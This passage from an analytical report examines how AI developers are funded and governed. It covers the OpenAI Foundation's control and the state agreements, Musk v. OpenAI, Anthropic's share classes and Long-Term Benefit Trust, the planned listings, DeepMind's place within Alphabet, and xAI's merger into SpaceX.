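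The exchange solved OpenAI's funding problem. The Paypers reported that in late March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. This weakens OpenAI's argument that it had to end nonprofit control to attract investment, because it raised three times SoftBank's original round while the charity still appointed the board. Investors evidently cared more about removing the caps on their returns than about ending the charity's control. A defender of the argument could reply that investors accepted that control only because they never expected it to hurt their interests.

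The March sale also diluted the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI issued new shares for the full $122 billion and nothing else changed, the stake fell from 26% to about 22%. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued it at close to $200 billion, which is consistent with that estimate.

### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it keeps its Class N shares, whatever percentage of the company it owns. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell the company or most of its assets. It needs the same approval to create other shares that can vote to elect directors, with an exception for acquisitions.

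*Not For Private Gain* found that, under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shares can also remove a director. However, shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements.

The Foundation's ordinary shares count in such a vote, so its percentage matters here. When it held 26%, removing a director it supported would have required the votes of about 90% of all other shares. At 22% the figure is about 86%, and it would be 67% if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares. Each funding round therefore makes it slightly easier for investors to remove a director they consider too cautious.

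The Foundation's most direct power is over safety. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its original members (OpenAI 2024). The committee now belongs to the Foundation and can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend all its meetings.

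The attorneys general also secured a rule that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On everything else, such as prices, lobbying or the choice of products, they have the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors to balance several interests, whereas before 2025 the mission came first in every decision.

Several other conditions help the two states check on OpenAI:

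- OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- Its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights, and must pay for any experts the state hires to review the proposal.
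- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

California can enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. But the agreement lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares. The attorney general would have three weeks to respond and would need to go to court to stop the board.

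### The largest charity in the United States

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The $26.8 billion figure appears to be the first public estimate of the warrant's value.

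In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. Its giving has since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. Not For Private Gain compares the Foundation's giving with the 5% of assets that a private foundation must spend each year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation, but 5% of its $167 billion in assets would be more than $8 billion.

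Part of the explanation is that the Foundation's wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, and it has little cash. To spend that wealth, it must either sell shares, which have no public market, or borrow against them. Selling would be much easier if OpenAI were listed on a stock exchange.

Owning so much of one company also gives the Foundation a reason to care about profit. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion, some 340 times what it gave away that year. Not For Private Gain raises a concern about the warrant in particular, because it pays only if the company grows very fast, while the Foundation's safety committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

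### The same people on both boards

Critics of the new structure most often object to who sits on the two boards. In October 2025 every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and said their members largely deferred to Altman.

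Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the public better than the earlier plan would have. But she doubted that people who also help run the company can judge it impartially: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint them would protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft but do little for the public.

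The attorneys general required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's AI testing centre, to its board and to the safety committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. If nobody has left since June, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board.

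The EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups objects on behalf of investors as well as the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar, both members of the coalition, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. The coalition asked the US securities regulator to delay or attach conditions to OpenAI's stock market listing until the company discloses such risks. It also complains that the company's charter never defines the "safety and security" decisions over which the Foundation has authority. California's attorney general has confirmed to the coalition that his investigation of OpenAI continues.

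A charity that has to keep raising money needs control that lasts after the shares are sold, though this may worry investors. Defenders of the settlement can also point out that the states now have specific promises to enforce. Before 2025, the states had broad powers over the charity but seldom used them in public. Even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring is contrary to OpenAI's mission, says the result may be more supervision in practice.

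There is a little evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did not publicly identify the models or the committee's concerns.

The Foundation also appears poorly equipped to supervise the company. As of September it had no chief executive and, as far as Not For Private Gain could find, no staff assigned to oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Part-time directors who depend on the company for information would struggle to challenge it on a technical question, even with strong legal rights.

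The attorneys general's conditions also don't address what defeated the board in 2023. Employees can still leave together, and Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. But Microsoft has less reason to hire those employees than it did then, because its stake in OpenAI would lose much of its value if they left.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024, claiming they had broken the charitable trust under which he gave his $38 million. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

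Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. The nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, explain that he had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Daily Journal reported that Microsoft won on the same ground. Musk promised to appeal.

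The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). One of OpenAI's lawyers said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts", but it had made no such finding. No court has yet decided whether a charity may do what OpenAI did, so the agreements with the two attorneys general remain the main legal limit on what OpenAI does next.

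### The planned listing

OpenAI has begun preparing to sell shares to the public. It sent a confidential draft filing to the securities regulator in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did the same (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). Anthropic listed in November, but OpenAI has not. It had aimed for the second half of 2026 but then leaned towards 2027, The Decoder reported, because markets were volatile, SpaceX's shares had done poorly after its listing, and OpenAI was making heavy losses. Altman also wants a valuation of $1 trillion.

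OpenAI still needs money. The Paypers reports that the company expects to spend about $85 billion more than it takes in during 2028, even if its sales double from the year before. If it covered that gap by selling shares at a $1 trillion valuation, the Foundation's stake would fall from about 22% to about 20%, or to about 18.5% at a $500 billion valuation. Recent revenue doesn't make the higher valuation easier to get, since EconoTimes reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

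Bracy and Aguilar say that OpenAI would be the first American charity to take a company it controls public. Foundations already control public companies in other countries, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose shares have traded for decades.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. Unless the Foundation agrees to weaken its rights and the attorneys general allow it to, public investors will buy shares on much the same terms as the investors who put in $122 billion in March.

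## Public benefit corporations and the trust that elects Anthropic's board

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC can sell voting shares, so the legal form gives investors little reason to stay away. It is much less clear whether the form by itself makes directors more careful.

### What Delaware law requires

The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires the directors to balance this benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. For example, a board could lawfully release a model now or spend three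 months on further safety tests, even if the delay would lose the company $2 billion in sales.

The duty therefore protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. This protection matters most when someone wants to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, their duty to shareholders left them no choice but to sell, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have considered how the sale would affect people other than shareholders.

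At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, no outsider has to check the statement and the company doesn't have to publish it. OpenAI went further by promising the attorneys general a public report every year. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even know how to measure "public benefit".

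Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing made this requirement far easier to meet. At the offer price of $83 a share, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, while the $2 million threshold required only about 24,100 shares. But shareholders can also sue on the grounds that the board has done too much for the public. People harmed by a model have no claim under this law unless they own shares, and no state official represents them as the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries.

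A Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation fairly easily. Until 2020, this required the votes of two-thirds of its shares. Delaware then repealed that rule, and the change now needs only a proposal from the board and a simple majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. The same reform made it easier to become a PBC. The software company Veeva, which had listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

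### How xAI gave up the status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024, which hardly anyone outside the company had noticed. Nevada's law differs from Delaware's in its details, but Musk controlled xAI, so he could presumably have made the same change in Delaware, where it would have required only the approval of the board and a majority of the votes.

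xAI announced later in May 2024 that it had raised $6 billion, but there is no public evidence that investors had demanded that it give up its PBC status. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised far more as PBCs. xAI's change is therefore weak evidence that funding needs force developers to change their legal form. It more strongly suggests that a company remains a PBC only as long as whoever controls the votes wants it to.

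McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned that a benefit corporation can treat the public as "a mere pretext" while pursuing profit. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose changing the law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A company could not escape this rule by changing its legal form.

By itself, PBC status requires directors to consider the public interest and report on it periodically, and it protects them if they put safety ahead of profit. But it doesn't require them to put safety first, and shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic's founders tried to fill that gap with special classes of shares.

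### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them, Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Earnings rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
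| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with a condition on one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote decides most questions that come before shareholders. The charter gives the Class F share whatever number of votes keeps it at 50.1% of the total. If A is the number of Class A shares, then

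votes of the Class F share = A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499 ≈ 1.004 × A

If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about 1.004 billion votes. The founders can therefore sell any number of new shares to pay for compute without losing their majority. In an ordinary company, each sale would reduce their percentage of the vote.

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. The seven together own roughly 13% of the company, but they could give away 98% of their shares and keep control through Class F. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

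Class N shares let Amazon and Google invest without getting votes. Together they own about 28% of the company, which would make them a powerful bloc if every share had one vote. If they sold to outsiders, the shares would gain votes, but Class A holders as a group would still have 49.9% of the vote. Such sales would therefore dilute the public's vote without reducing the founders'.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. These shares give the fund no say in the general vote either.

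Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' Class E shares in September as planned tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders in effect elect the other three, but this usual description omits a limit on the trust's fourth seat. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates this director, who can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

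Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, which normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. Nasdaq exempts any "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Class F share.

Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model and the founders want to release it. The trustees can replace three directors with people who share their view, and the founders can count on three others. The seventh director decides the vote, and neither side can replace that person alone. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees lose and can't change the result without persuading the founders' committee. Gadinis likewise says that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

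A vacant seat would also favour the founders if the chief executive could break ties, as he could under the charter in force before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), points out that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the trust had still not named a successor on 7 October. For those five months the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of the six directors in office. The post mentions no condition on the fourth seat, so Anthropic may have added the condition as part of the listing.

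The trustees themselves choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner notes that one of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Lichtenberg lists the other four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
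- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise the trust is supposed to have. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with this background may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is honest, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a particular model is dangerous.

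Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. That power is mostly indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and the pre-listing charter entitled them to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. Otherwise they have to act through the directors they choose.

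### How the trust or the founders could lose power

Under Delaware law, holders of a class of shares usually get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm the rights of that class. The pre-listing charter also required the trust's consent to convert its special shares into ordinary ones. Anyone who wanted to remove the trust without its consent therefore needed a way outside the charter, most likely in the trust agreement, which loops noted was not public.

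NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes how this could happen. It would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether a model was safe, founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralise their powers. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly. If the founders need the employees' support, as both suggest, the Class F share is probably not enough to win this vote alone.

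Unanimity is hard to reach. If each of the seven founders independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real founders talk to each other and share financial interests, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a trustee would need to persuade only one founder to refuse in order to preserve the trust.

The original design gave outside investors more power over the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped create the trust, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change its arrangements, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. If NPR's account is right, investors can no longer remove the trust without the founders, however many of them agree, so the trust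 is safer from investors but depends more on the founders' goodwill.

The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their company. The Class F share then disappears, and Class A shareholders elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which could be decades away. In the general vote, the trustees would then face ordinary shareholders, who might care less than the founders do about Anthropic's purpose.

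### What investors bought in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic reported the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. At the same time, the company sold 313 million Class N shares privately for about $26.0 billion to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Microsoft, Micron and TSMC Partners together paid about $2.5 billion of that $26.0 billion.

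Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale after fees. Yet it warned Class A buyers in its prospectus that they would generally be unable to affect any vote, and Class N buyers got no vote.

This is the best evidence so far against a broad version of the funding argument's third premise, that some structures cannot give investors returns or control without becoming something else. Anthropic offered returns without control, and investors accepted on a record scale. They also gave up some control. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director, the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders' share outvotes everyone else for all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

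The prices also suggest that buyers placed little value on votes. The seven companies paid $83 for a share without a vote, the same price the public paid for a share with one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Class N share generally gains a vote when its owner sells it to an outsider. But the Class A shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, about 7% above the offer price.

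Past returns may have reassured buyers. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that giving shareholders weaker votes raises returns, because founders can usually insist on extra votes only when investors badly want the shares, so the companies with more than one class were probably more promising from the start.

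The same caution applies to Anthropic. It sold these shares after its revenue had grown several-fold within a year, and in Aghion and Bolton's model, investors ask for less control when they are confident of being repaid. The trust's history fits the model quite well. Anthropic created the trust's special shares at the close of its Series C funding round in 2023, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its investors then accepted a trust that a large enough majority of them could undo. Three years later, when Anthropic had far more revenue, they accepted one that they can't undo without the founders. Investors might not accept either arrangement from a developer with a large funding gap and few customers.

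The listing also provides little evidence about charities and cooperatives, which have no Class A shares to offer. It shows only that a company can combine PBC status, a trust and non-voting shares and still raise more money than any previous public offering.

### Founders or trustees

The new money did not give outside investors control, but the founders gained power while raising it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the plan was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. A critic can accept that investors didn't take over and still say that the trust lost power, because before the listing the founders had no special share and, as far as the public documents show, no say over the trust's fourth seat.

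Anthropic defends founder control as a way to protect its purpose. In the prospectus, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The practical case for this view is that if Class A holders had the whole general vote, large funds could elect three directors and press them to release models faster. The founders know the technology much better than the funds do, and several of them left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety.

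This defence works only if the founders remain cautious even when caution is expensive. The trust was meant to guard against the possibility that they won't. There is no public record of the trust opposing them, so nobody can say how such a dispute would end. In 2023, when Anthropic was a small company, the lawyers who helped design the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment"; the company is now worth more than $1 trillion.

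### Amoral drift

Legal scholars worry that companies with a public purpose tend to lose it over time, even when nobody sets out to abandon it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift", and in a 2017 paper they explained how a takeover can cause it. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 and a bidder offers $120 because he plans to raise profits by cutting safety work. A shareholder who owns 1,000 of the company's billion shares may hate the plan, but if she refuses, she gives up $20,000 and almost certainly doesn't stop the sale. Enough shareholders reason this way that the bid succeeds, even though some of them would have rejected it if the decision had been theirs alone.

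*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to AI developers and begins with the race for capital that followed the release of ChatGPT. Tallarita had already used it to explain Sam Altman's 2023 return to OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his view that creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, and that a company serious about its purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". Anthropic has constrained its investors very effectively, but by Tallarita's standard it moved in the wrong direction on executives when it gave them a majority of the general vote.

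The takeover that Hart and Zingales describe could not happen at Anthropic against the wishes of the founders and the trust. The trust can't sell its share, and a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. If Anthropic drifts, it will be because the people who already control it change their goals.

Pay is one reason Anthropic's executives and employees might resist a board decision that lowered the share price. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, but each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each, or about $17 million if that total includes the founders. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of that equity by about $23 billion. In 2023, OpenAI employees with much less at stake defeated a board that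 had the legal right to act.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which greatly reduces what a lower share price would cost them personally. They still have reason to care about the price, because the causes they plan to support would lose that money instead. A founder who believes those causes save lives may care more about that loss than about a personal one.

The share price also affects what the company can do. A lower price makes Anthropic's share-based pay less attractive, and researchers can move to competitors. At half the price, Anthropic would also have to issue twice as many new shares to raise the same sum. Tallarita told NPR that investors will have reasons to press the company if a safety decision hurts its results. They can't vote out the directors, but they can sell their shares, which would lower the price.

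Anthropic's own statements differ on how much it would give up for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus three weeks earlier and thought it played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also understood it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The prospectus may understate the founders' resolve because it was written with lawyers for investors, but a speech on listing day may just as easily overstate it.

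Evidence from other industries makes drift seem less of a concern. McDonnell and Rozenshtein reviewed research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark and also have boards that shareholders can't replace. Most studies found that these companies performed about as well financially as similar ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social record, but it suggests they do at least as well as ordinary companies. But an established brewer or drug maker seldom needs to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, so these companies may never have faced the pressure that a frontier developer does.

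Gadinis expects the listing itself to help in one respect, because a public company has to disclose more and faces questions from many more people. He thinks the wish to earn investors' trust could restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does. This seems plausible for dangers that would also cost investors money, such as a scandal that drives customers away. It is less convincing for harm that falls entirely on outsiders, because shareholders have no financial reason to ask about it.

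Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have almost the opposite worry. They object that at OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, investors supply the capital while people they didn't choose have the last word on how to balance profit against the mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their paper. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with authority over its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000, and the two sides later went to court over the extent of that authority.

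If Fried and Reiter are right that such guardians can override investors, drift is not inevitable. But investors would then have good reason to pay less for the shares, and the developer would have to sell a larger stake to buy the same amount of compute. November's sale showed no obvious sign of such a discount, although its buyers had never seen Anthropic's trustees cost them money.

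## Ownership by a larger company

Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, pays for its compute, so Google DeepMind has never had to ask investors to accept a trust or a charity. Under this arrangement, called internal funding, a company with large profits from other businesses, such as search advertising, fills an AI unit's funding gap. The unit sells no shares and has no independent board for investors to weaken. But it still depends on its parent for money, and a developer that joins a larger company may have to give up its own safeguards to do so.

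### Owning the supplier

Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that hold-up often leads companies to buy their suppliers. If the publisher in their example owns the press, neither side can gain by threatening the other, and the price one charges the other only determines which part of the company records the profit. Alphabet designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and employs DeepMind's researchers, so hold-up is hardly a concern.

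DeepMind can't buy compute from another supplier, so it gets only as much as Alphabet chooses to give it. Google's cloud division wants the same chips for its customers, some of which, like Anthropic, compete with DeepMind. A parent company that cared only about profit would rent chips to an outsider whenever the rent was higher than what DeepMind was likely to earn by using them.

### What the largest companies spend

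Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta but not at Microsoft. Amazon's figure is for the past year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and Meta's is for the quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*).

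| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | Positive in the quarter |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter |

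OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised about $117 billion in November. Together, these sums equal about a third of the $720–740 billion the four companies expect to spend this year. This comparison overstates the large companies' advantage, because much of their spending pays for capacity they rent to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's total also covers its shops and warehouses, and only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending went to the cloud division. Alphabet's accounts don't show how much of its capacity DeepMind uses.

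Even these companies have begun to need outside money. Alphabet (2026) reported $174 billion of cash from operations in the year to March. If that figure didn't grow, it would fall $21–31 billion short of the capital spending Alphabet planned for 2026. Alphabet had already borrowed more than $85 billion in a year, and in June it began selling shares. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) puts the final size of the offerings at $90 billion, including $40 billion of shares that Alphabet can sell gradually. Alphabet expected to spend about $30 billion of the proceeds on taxes due when employees receive their shares, so not all of the money will buy chips.

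Alphabet's founders gave up very little control in the sale. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company, bought $10 billion of the shares, half of them voting and half non-voting. It paid $351.81 per voting share and $348.20 per non-voting share, so the vote added about 1% to the price. A vote is worth little when the founders hold most of the votes through another class of shares. Alphabet's new shareholders therefore got much the same thing as Anthropic's, a claim on earnings with almost no say in the company's decisions.

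Investors can still sell their shares. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Slower growth in search advertising, the business that pays for DeepMind, seems to have worried investors at least as much as AI spending, so it isn't clear that they wanted Alphabet to spend less on AI.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

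Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman later tried to separate it from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby, who writes that the two men persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the separation. Their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree.

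DeepMind's leaders also proposed less drastic changes, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

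Compute costs were probably only part of the reason DeepMind stayed within Alphabet. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and Alphabet waived a £1.1 billion debt that DeepMind owed it. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered losses of that size for less than two years, and only if Google, the source of nearly all DeepMind's revenue, had kept buying its services. A richer backer might have solved that problem, but Alphabet could still have refused to let DeepMind go, because it owned the company and had no obvious commercial reason to agree.

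DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, before they sold the company. After the sale, they had to ask its owner for rights they no longer had. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, never sold its right to appoint the board, so OpenAI's investors had to negotiate with the charity and two attorneys general over every change.

### xAI and the SpaceX listing

Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI, another of his companies, in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX reportedly paid entirely in its own shares, and xAI had been raising about $20 billion from investors shortly before the deal (TaxProf Blog, 2026, *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO*).

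xAI appears to have needed rescue even though it could raise $20 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports billions of dollars of debt and revenue that came largely from Musk's other businesses. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts capital spending on AI at $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, $20 billion would last less than eight months, even before counting the AI unit's operating losses.

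SpaceX could not have paid for this out of its profits either. Tunguz's *SpaceX S1 analysis* breaks down the 2025 results, which are reported as if the two companies had already merged. Starlink, the satellite internet service, made about $4.4 billion in operating profit, a 39% margin on revenue of $11.4 billion, while the AI unit's capital spending was $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion to $15.85 billion, which would have lasted less than two quarters at the same pace.

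The merger gave xAI a parent that could sell shares on far better terms. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Press reports valued xAI at $250 billion in the merger. If xAI had raised $75 billion alone at that valuation, the new investors would have owned 75 ÷ (250 + 75), or 23% of it. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, at which $75 billion would buy only about 4% of the company. To get these terms, xAI's shareholders had exchanged all of xAI for about a fifth of the combined company. Investors who wanted a stake in rockets or Starlink also had to take on a share of the AI losses.

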